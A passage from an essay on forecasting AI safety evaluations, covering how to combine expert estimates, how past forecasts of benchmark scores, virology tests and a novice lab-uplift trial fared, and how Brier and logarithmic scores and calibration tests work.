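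The Cybench workshop is harder to interpret. On the fourth task, one member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after five minutes with two colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. That expert may have been persuaded by a good argument or may have just deferred to the others. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25, although both groups had read the same material. If people had mainly been sharing facts about the task, the averages should have moved closer together. More likely, each group settled on its own argument and never heard the other group's. Letting the groups read each other's reasons before the second estimate would have taken a few minutes and might have narrowed the gap.

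Discussion is still useful as long as everyone records a private estimate first. The organiser should keep the estimates from both rounds and ask anyone whose estimate changes a lot to write down why. If she can't name an argument or a fact, she may only have followed the others. Large panels also seem unnecessary. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did about as well as the average of all 58 people, so an organiser with 15 experts could run two separate groups and see whether they reach similar answers.

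### Three ways to combine five numbers

Suppose five forecasters give a model a 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% chance of crossing a threshold (an invented panel).

| Rule | Calculation | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the five probabilities and divide by five | 31% |
| Median | Take the middle one | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability | 25% |

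For the geometric mean of odds, the five odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 4. Their product is about 0.0039, the fifth root of that is 0.33, and converting back to a probability gives 0.33 / 1.33, or about 25%. A developer whose break-even probability is 25% would start building safeguards if it used the mean and wait if it used the median. With the geometric mean of odds, the combined forecast would be almost exactly equal to the break-even probability. The organiser should therefore choose the rule before seeing the forecasts.

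The mean is easiest to defend when the panellists hold rival theories and nobody knows which is right. If each of the five has a one-in-five chance of being the one with the right theory, the probability is the mean of their forecasts, 31%. The mean's Brier score is also guaranteed to be at least as good as the average of the panellists' scores, whatever the outcome. If the model crosses the threshold, the panellists' scores average 0.55 and the mean forecast scores 0.48. If it doesn't, their scores average 0.17 and the mean forecast scores 0.10. This advantage grows as the panellists disagree more, though the best panellist may still do better than the mean.

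One weakness of the mean is that it weights each theory by its number of supporters. On the hardest Cybench task, Group A had three votes and Group B two, partly because of who had left early. Giving the two groups equal weight would lower the average from 58% to 55%.

The median is useful when some estimates may be mistakes. On the easiest Cybench task, one estimate of 75% pulled the first-round mean up to 35%, while the median was 28%. After discussion, both were 28%, so the median had already largely corrected for the outlier. But a well-founded extreme estimate also has little effect on the median. If the fifth forecaster on the invented panel has seen the unreleased model and raises her estimate from 80% to 99%, the median stays at 20%.

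The geometric mean of odds fits best with updating on evidence. Suppose all five forecasters learn of a test result with a likelihood ratio of 3. The combined forecast is 50% whether they update before the organiser combines their odds or the organiser combines first and then updates. With the mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 48% and combining first gives 57%. However, one forecaster who is careless with small probabilities can dominate the geometric mean. If the first panellist had said 0.01% instead of 5%, the combined forecast would have dropped from 25% to 9%, while the mean of the probabilities would have fallen only to 30%.

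The mean, which Hemming and colleagues used, is a reasonable default for a panel that has been through IDEA. By the second round, the members have corrected most misreadings and shared much of their evidence, so any remaining disagreement is often between theories. Without a discussion, the median is safer. Some organisers instead give more weight to people who did well on test questions. Whichever method they use, organisers should also publish the individual estimates, because a combined 58% looks the same whether everyone said 58% or the panel split into two camps.

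The size of the possible loss from a dangerous capability already lowers the break-even probability. An organiser who also chooses the combining rule that gives the highest forecast, out of fear of that capability, would count the loss twice.

### Pushing the result away from 50%

Averages can be too cautious when panellists hold different pieces of evidence. In an invented example, three forecasters start from 50%, and each has a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each forecasts 75%, and every rule in the table also gives 75%. But someone who had all three pieces would multiply the starting odds by 27 and forecast 96%.

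One remedy is to raise the combined odds to a power greater than 1:

new odds = combined odds^a.

With a = 1.5, a forecast of 75% becomes 84%, and one of 25% becomes 16%. Some evidence suggests that plain averages need this adjustment. Wintle and colleagues note that in earlier research on repeated studies, survey averages were less extreme than the prices in prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. The averages therefore did less well when the forecasts were already reasonably good.

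The push becomes risky once panellists have shared what they know. If the three forecasters have told each other about their evidence and used it properly, each is already at 96%, and pushing that to 99% would count the same evidence twice. If all three relied on the same piece of evidence to begin with, 75% was already right. Choosing a sensible power requires a record of how far a panel's past averages fell short, and few panels have made enough forecasts about AI evaluations to have one.

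For rare events, pushing the combined forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 10%, and each has independent evidence that triples the odds. Each says 25%, but their combined evidence supports 50%. The formula lowers their 25% to 16%, because it treats any forecast below 50% as evidence for "no". The forecast should be pushed away from the 10% base rate, not from 50%. If the forecasters have already discussed the question thoroughly, it is usually better not to adjust the combined figure.

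## How accurate have forecasts of AI safety evaluations been?

Few people have made numerical forecasts of safety evaluation results, so the evidence comes from a handful of studies. They cover OpenAI's risk levels and five test scores in 2025, a written virology test, a laboratory trial with novices, and METR's time horizon for 2026. Forecasts of test scores were mostly close or too low, while forecasts of the laboratory trial were far too high.

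### Risk levels and test scores in 2025

The AI 2025 survey drew its 421 respondents mainly from its organisers' followers on X and the readers of their newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts therefore reflect the views of people who followed AI closely and expected fast progress around the start of 2025.

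| OpenAI's risk level by the end of 2025 | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |
| CBRN, High or higher | 30% | Disputed: "ambiguous" in May 2025, "Yes" in January 2026 |
| Persuasion, High or higher | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The median respondent favoured the correct outcome on cybersecurity and autonomy, though without much confidence. The 60% for cybersecurity may have been a little low, since OpenAI gave Deep Research its Medium grade on 25 February 2025, five weeks after the survey closed. The 30% for CBRN favoured the wrong outcome if the answer was Yes, but even an undisputed Yes wouldn't show that it was a bad forecast. Two clear outcomes and a disputed one are too few to tell whether people can forecast risk levels.

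The test scores are more informative because they show how far each forecast missed.

| Test | Best score when respondents forecast | Median forecast | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
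| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasts missed by the most on Cybench, the test most relevant to safety, partly because Dean and Lifland gave respondents a starting score of 35%, ten points below the US government's result for o1. If respondents expected a certain amount of progress from whatever starting score they saw, and progress follows an S-curve, their forecast of 62% would have been about 71% had they been given 45%. The wrong starting score would then account for nine points of the 20-point miss, and the respondents' own error for the other 11. Nine is probably an upper limit, because some respondents didn't reason from the starting score at all.

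The median FrontierMath forecast was very close to the final score, partly by accident. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best known score from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The survey's leaderboard has 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it, and the two errors roughly cancelled when the organisers pooled everyone. If the survey had closed before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have been about 10%, the worst in the table.

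Familiarity with a test did not prevent forecasting errors. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, but its write-up's author expected in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The author now attributes this error partly to reading too much into o3's jump. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks, probably because they had not looked up the maximum.

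People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as well as people who expected them later. AI Futures Project staff did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median respondent expected. Their worst forecasts were too high, on SWE-bench Verified for one of them and on RE-Bench for two others.

### One forecaster's review of her own numbers

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her forecasts in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had registered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every test except FrontierMath, so her errors were mostly in the opposite direction from the median respondent's. She thought her forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels were fine.

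Her worst miss was on a question about revenue rather than safety, but her account of it is useful to anyone reviewing a forecast. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by 12). She forecast $17 billion, and the result was about $30.5 billion. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which did come to about $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth factor, in which case the misreading made no difference. A more likely cause was the starting figure itself. The survey gave about $4.5 billion for the end of 2024, but a friend who looked into it thought the real number was about $6.4 billion. With her growth factor, the higher figure would have produced a forecast of $24 billion and removed about half of the error.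 Her first explanation fitted the numbers but was wrong because it didn't match how she had made the forecast.

When the longest 50% time horizon on record was 4 hours 49 minutes, Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. She writes in a follow-up, *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), that this already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. The jump may therefore have been much smaller or larger than it looked. Still, anyone who had lowered all of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 because those for 2025 were too high would probably have made this one less accurate.

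### When would AI match the best virologists?

In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach capabilities that might make an attack easier. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. One of these capabilities was outscoring the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

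Experts and superforecasters both expected the capabilities to take until 2030 or later. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's abstract, reports that the median respondent's date for the virology test was after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, which had helped to create the test, to compare the models with the teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team in April 2025. This was within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

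Much of this error was about what models could already do. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median virologist is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, better than about three-quarters of the virologists. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests and found that the top score on the text-only part of the virology test rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025.

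A respondent who knew all this would have found it hard to predict that AI would take more than five years to match the top team. But the comparison with virologists was published many months after the models were released, so she would have had to guess how good they already were. The study is good evidence that experts were out of date about AI, but weaker evidence about how well they can forecast when they have the current scores.

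### Novices in a laboratory

A written test can show that a model knows how to fix a failed experiment, but someone without training would still have to carry the experiment out. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial to test whether models help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

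All participants received four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them materials and goals but no protocols. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three of these tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks are a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%).

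Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both percentages. The table shows their median forecasts, taken from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, and the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit. The last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

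| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | – |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |

All the forecasts were too high, and the people who designed the trial missed by more than the typical forecaster. Luck can't explain the error in the forecasts for language models. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded, and four or fewer successes would have been almost impossible. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer would happen less than 1% of the time. The 12% forecast for the internet group may have been nearly right, since a group of 76 with a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer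 successes about 9% of the time.

There are two errors mixed together in the 27%. Forecasters overrated how well novices would do without help, and they overrated how much the models would add. Suppose they had known the internet group's result of 6.6% and still expected language models to multiply it by 2.3. They would have forecast about 15%. Roughly half of the 22-point miss therefore came from overrating the novices and half from overrating the models. (This treats the ratio of two medians as if it were one person's forecast, so it is only a rough guide.)

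The trial gives much weaker evidence about the models than about the novices. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. They calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had a 73% chance of detecting a threefold increase in the odds and only a 36% chance of detecting a twofold one. The forecasters' medians imply about a 2.7-fold increase, which the trial could quite easily have missed even if it were the true effect.

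Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. On the cell task alone, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the language model group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than the main result. Parry and colleagues are probably right that the models were less useful than forecasters expected, but the trial is weaker evidence for this than the gap between 27% and 5.2% suggests.

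Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, their median forecast was that 7% of the language-model group would succeed, and half of the forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%. This looks like an overcorrection, because four successes out of 77 in the original trial are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, and one extra success in a group of that size adds 1.3 points. The forecasters had also seen each other's numbers, which may explain why they agreed so closely despite this uncertainty.

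### Did superforecasters do better than specialists?

In the laboratory trial, the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, were closest to the result, and those of virologists were furthest from it. Parry and colleagues also identified the 15 forecasters who did best across 12 questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

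Parry and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that one noisy result can't settle whether forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. None of their comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The closest to significance was for forecasts about the language-model group, where the virologists' median was 40% and everyone else's was 20% (p = 0.065, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 15 if the groups did not really differ). For superforecasters against all the specialists, the p-values were 0.239 for forecasts about the language-model group and 0.727 for forecasts about the group without language models. These tests compare averages, but the published forecasts are medians, so a few extreme answers could hide a real difference between typical members of the groups.

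Parry and colleagues also checked the ranking by resampling. They repeatedly drew a new set of forecasters at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the medians. In more than 75% of the draws, superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. They call this ranking robust, which seems generous for an order that may change in up to a quarter of draws.

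The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. The virologists were badly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they expected language models to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists' figure is closer to both the raw result of 0.8 and the pooled estimate of 1.4. For a safety evaluation, the model's effect usually matters more than the participants' skill, and the virologists may have forecast that effect better, though seventeen people are too few to be sure of this either.

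The virologists may have given high numbers because they do these tasks routinely and have forgotten how hard they were to learn. Hong and colleagues also underestimated the difficulty. The experts they consulted and their own pilot tests had suggested that the procedures would be considerably easier for novices than they turned out to be.

The other studies don't show a clear advantage for superforecasters. On the virology test, their forecasts were as late as the biologists'. A group that tends to give low numbers will look accurate only when little happens, so the laboratory trial alone doesn't show whether superforecasters were skilled or just cautious. By 2026, however, superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on every question about AI.

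### The panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's AI panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For one question, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this horizon alongside the 50% one. The 80% horizon is much shorter because it requires success 80% of the time.

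| | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Best at the start of the survey, 20 April 2026 | 1.5 hours |
| Public's median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3 hours |
| Experts' median forecast | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 3.5 hours |
| METR's result for a preview of Claude Mythos, 8 May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The best result had already passed the public's forecast before the survey closed, and it was less than half an hour short of the other two forecasts with more than seven months of the year left. Since the question is about the longest horizon, later results cannot lower the answer. An increase in the horizon from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December would have meant doubling about every seven months, but the first doubling took less than three weeks.

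The trend before the survey was also faster than that. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Rising from 27 minutes to 1.5 hours by April means doubling in under three months. METR changed its tasks in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, and The Decoder noted that 27 minutes was about the same as for older models. A forecaster could reasonably have treated the spring's jump as a one-off. But the median forecasts allowed for so little further progress that one strong model accounted for most of it.

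All three medians will probably turn out too low, though the question doesn't resolve until the end of the year and METR's measurements are noisy. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same forecasts on this question. They differed more on when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

### Why too low on written tests and too high in the laboratory?

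The contrast is not entirely consistent. Forecasts were too low for the virology test, Cybench and OSWorld, but the median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. There has also been only one laboratory trial of this size. Several explanations are still worth checking against the results.

A popular view is that AI does better on tests than in the real world, and that forecasters haven't grasped the difference. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons, and forecasts built on them, greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in actual research. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while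 real work is messier. The laboratory trial fits this view well.

Two findings together make it hard to defend a general rule that forecasters overrate AI's practical effects. The first concerns revenue, which depends on whether customers find the models useful. The median respondent to the AI 2025 survey forecast only about half of the revenue that the three companies reached. The second concerns AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported in November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This second counterexample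 is weak, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times starts where Greenblatt's ends, METR measured progress on easily checked tasks, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report.

Outdated or missing starting scores explain more of the errors on tests. The two worst misses were on Cybench, where respondents had an old score, and the virology test, where they probably had none. Forecasts were mostly closer when respondents had a current score, although the OSWorld forecast was still 13 points too low. For the laboratory trial, forecasters had no starting point because earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer. That explains why their forecasts could be so far off, but not why they were too high.

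The answer to a question about the best score by a certain date depends on whichever developer does best, whereas the trial measured how ordinary people did with the models of one summer. If each of five developers has a 40% chance of beating some score (invented figures) and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 92%. Someone who pictures a typical model will guess too low. This mistake probably helped make the Cybench forecast too low. But many developers also competed on SWE-bench Verified, so the same mistake should have made that forecast too low, and it was too high.

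Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known how to use the models. Unlike an expert, a beginner may not spot a wrong answer or ask a better question. Some of their data support this explanation. Two-fifths of the people with language models never uploaded an image, and the group's opinion of how much the models helped fell between the second week and the eighth. But people who used the models more did no better on the cell task, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides stronger evidence against a simple version of this explanation. It reports that language models enabled people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level on tasks done on a computer, so beginners can evidently get good answers from a model for that kind of work.

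That points towards the physical work, which depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos show people what to do with their hands. But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells relies heavily on such skills, yet novices did much better at it than the researchers had expected, and language models seemed to help most with it. The models themselves caused at least some of the failure, because they often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, a task that involves a good deal of planning on a computer.

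The simpler explanation, that forecasters overestimated the novices, has the best support. They also overestimated the internet group, which had no language models, so misjudging the models can't explain the whole error. Success required completing three separate tasks within eight weeks, so small errors about each task multiplied. Suppose the tasks were equally hard and independent. A 40% chance of completing each task would give a 6.4% chance of completing all three, close to the actual result. A 50% chance would give 12.5%, and a 65% chance would give 27%, close to the two median forecasts. Overestimating the chance of completing each task by ten percentage points would be enough to double the forecast for the internet group. Hong and colleagues also cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, so an overestimate of the models' effect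 would be unsurprising even if the treatment had nothing to do with AI.

If this is right, better information about novices would have improved the forecasts more than better information about language models. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend larger pilot studies, and a pilot wouldn't need to be very large to catch the worst errors. In a pilot of 20 novices, the chance that at most one succeeds is under 1% at the 30% success rate the virologists forecast, but about 62% at the rate the trial found.

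## Can calibration be tested when each evaluation happens only once?

The median respondent to the AI 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that the question about OpenAI's CBRN level would resolve Yes, and the organisers eventually resolved it that way. This doesn't show that 30% was too low, since events with a 30% probability happen three times in ten. A single outcome can refute a yes-or-no forecast only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%.

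A single outcome can still shift trust between forecasters a little. Suppose another forecaster had said 60%, twice the median respondent's 30%. After a Yes, an observer who had trusted both equally should favour the 60% forecaster by 2 to 1. This is weak evidence, and many forecasts differ by less than a factor of two. An observer needs many of a person's 30% forecasts to check whether they are well calibrated.

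### What does 30% mean for a single event?

Frequentists define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Under this definition, a coin tossed only once has either a 0% or a 100% probability of landing heads, regardless of how it is weighted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this the "problem of the single case". Likewise, the probability that OpenAI would report a High model in 2025 was either 0% or 100% all along.

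The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability only for infinite sequences of repeated trials, so he wrote that the "probability of death" of one particular person "has no meaning at all for us". His definition also rules out probabilities for any finite group, even a million people. A frequentist who allows finite groups still has to choose which cases to count. Applying Laplace's rule to OpenAI's earlier launches gave 17%, 50% or 83%, depending on which launches the forecaster counted.

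Subjectivists treat a probability as a degree of belief. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it by the price at which someone would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, so a price of $30 means a probability of 30%. But this definition gives no reason to prefer 30% to 3%. Under the most permissive form of subjectivism, a person only has to keep her probabilities consistent with one another and update them consistently on new evidence.

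Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and early subjectivist, suggested judging the habit behind a belief. If someone concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever she sees that it is yellow, the best probability for her to use is the share of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Similarly, a forecaster might habitually say 30% when a model's early scores are good but its developer sounds cautious. If that habit is wrong, enough outcomes will reveal the error. This is probably the most useful way to think about calibration for one-off events, though it assumes that the forecaster keeps the same habit for long enough.

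### Scores that reward honesty

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau remarked that people had argued for more than half a century about checking weather forecasts, largely because they couldn't agree on a scale of goodness. His score for a single forecast of probability q is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better on both.

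*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists these two alongside a simpler measure, the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, which has a serious fault. Suppose a forecaster believes a model has a 30% chance of crossing a threshold. The table gives the score she should expect from each answer she could give.

| Probability she reports | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected plain distance |
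|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under the first two scores she does best by reporting 30%. Under plain distance she does best by reporting 0%, which she doesn't believe.

The algebra shows that this holds for any belief p. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

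She can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only if she reports q = p. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below p, zero at q = p and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is again lowest when she reports her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score "strictly proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her true belief.

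The two scores differ most for small probabilities. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance that a model will cross a threshold, another gives 0.1%, and the model crosses it, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore suits dangers for which the break-even probability is very low, although a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens makes a forecaster's average score infinite. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

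A forecaster does best by reporting her probabilities honestly only if she cares about nothing but her expected score. An employee who would get into trouble for publicly predicting that her company's model will reach Critical may accept a worse expected score to avoid that.

### Calibrated forecasts can still be useless

A good Brier score requires more than calibration. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split it into three parts:

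Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

"Resolution" here means how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, not the process of deciding how a question came out.

To calculate the parts, an observer groups the forecasts by stated probability. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions about evaluations (an invented record):

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
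|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Calibration, as in the trivia experiments, is the average squared gap between stated probability and frequency. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so calibration is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, which is 7 out of 20, or 35%. Both gaps are 25 points, so resolution is 0.0625. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The Brier score is calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.025 − 0.0625 + 0.2275 = 0.19.

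The first forecaster is overconfident but still more useful than a second forecaster who said 35% every time. The second would be perfectly calibrated, but she would have no resolution because she treats all the events alike, and her score would be 0.2275.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same parts by comparing the scores of different forecasts. Replacing the first forecaster's numbers with the observed frequencies, so that 20% becomes 10% and 80% becomes 60%, would lower her score from 0.19 to 0.165. The difference of 0.025 is the calibration term. Always forecasting 35% would score 0.2275, and the difference between that and 0.165 is the resolution term.

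Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can repair poor calibration but not poor resolution. If a developer learns that events a forecaster gives an 80% chance usually happen about 60% of the time, it can adjust the forecasts itself, but no such adjustment is possible when the forecaster can't tell which models are dangerous.

The correction needs a lot of data, though. Six events out of ten are compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so replacing 80% with 60% could make the next ten forecasts worse. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split, calculated from a sample, overstates how good the corrected forecasts would be. In their trivia experiments, Koriat and colleagues considered these measures "extremely unstable" for the ten answers each person gave under each instruction,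 so they pooled all 68 people's answers.

### One ruling decides the verdict

Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels can be checked against at most three outcomes. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for CBRN and 65% for model autonomy, and Epoch AI counts all three outcomes as Yes. These forecasts have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225)/3 = 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

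The organisers originally planned to leave CBRN, the disputed question, unresolved. The table shows the average scores under each possible ruling.

| CBRN question | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as Yes | 0.2575 | 0.715 |
| Dropped | 0.141 | 0.471 |
| Counted as No | 0.124 | 0.433 |
| Always saying 50%, under any ruling | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The respondents did slightly worse than a coin flip if the question is counted as a Yes, but much better than one if it is left out. Both the models and the respondents' opinion of them are the same in every row of the table.

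Even the worst of these scores, 0.2575, would not be unusual for accurate forecasts. If the three medians had been exactly right and the questions independent, the expected Brier score would have been 0.226, and a score of 0.2575 or worse would have occurred about 40% of the time.

Murphy's split doesn't help here. Each of the three forecasts has a different probability, so each forms a group of one, and all the events happened. Uncertainty and resolution are therefore both zero, and the calibration term equals the whole score of 0.2575. This would be true of any three different forecasts followed by three Yeses, so it doesn't show that poor calibration was the respondents' only fault.

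### How many outcomes would be enough?

Suppose a forecaster gives many events an 80% probability, and an observer wants to know whether they really happen 80% of the time or only 60%. He wants a test that a well-calibrated forecaster will fail by bad luck no more than 5% of the time (the significance level) and that the overconfident one will fail 80% of the time (the power). The number of independent events he needs is about

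n = [(1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))) / (p − r)]²,

where p is the stated probability and r is the true frequency. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, n is about 36.

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 36 events an 80% chance, she can expect about 29 to happen, with a standard deviation of 2.4. She fails the test if 24 or fewer happen. She also fails if 34 or more happen, which would suggest that her 80% was too low. If the true frequency is 60%, the expected number is about 22, and she usually fails.

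Smaller errors take far more events to detect.

| Stated probability | True frequency | Independent events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 30% | 50% | 44 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 5% | 10% | 185 |
| 1% | 2% | About 980 |

The formula is only approximate for the small probabilities, but the pattern is clear. It is discouraging for forecasts of rare dangers, where the difference between 1% and 2% may determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

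The survey had four questions about OpenAI's risk levels for 2025. At that rate it would take nine years to collect 36 outcomes, or 18 years if only two a year resolve without dispute. All 36 forecasts would also have to be 80%. An observer can shorten the wait by testing all of a forecaster's probabilities together, for example by comparing the number of events that happened with the sum of the probabilities. But this hides errors that cancel, such as 20% forecasts that were too low and 80% forecasts that were too high.

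### Several tests of one model are not several independent events

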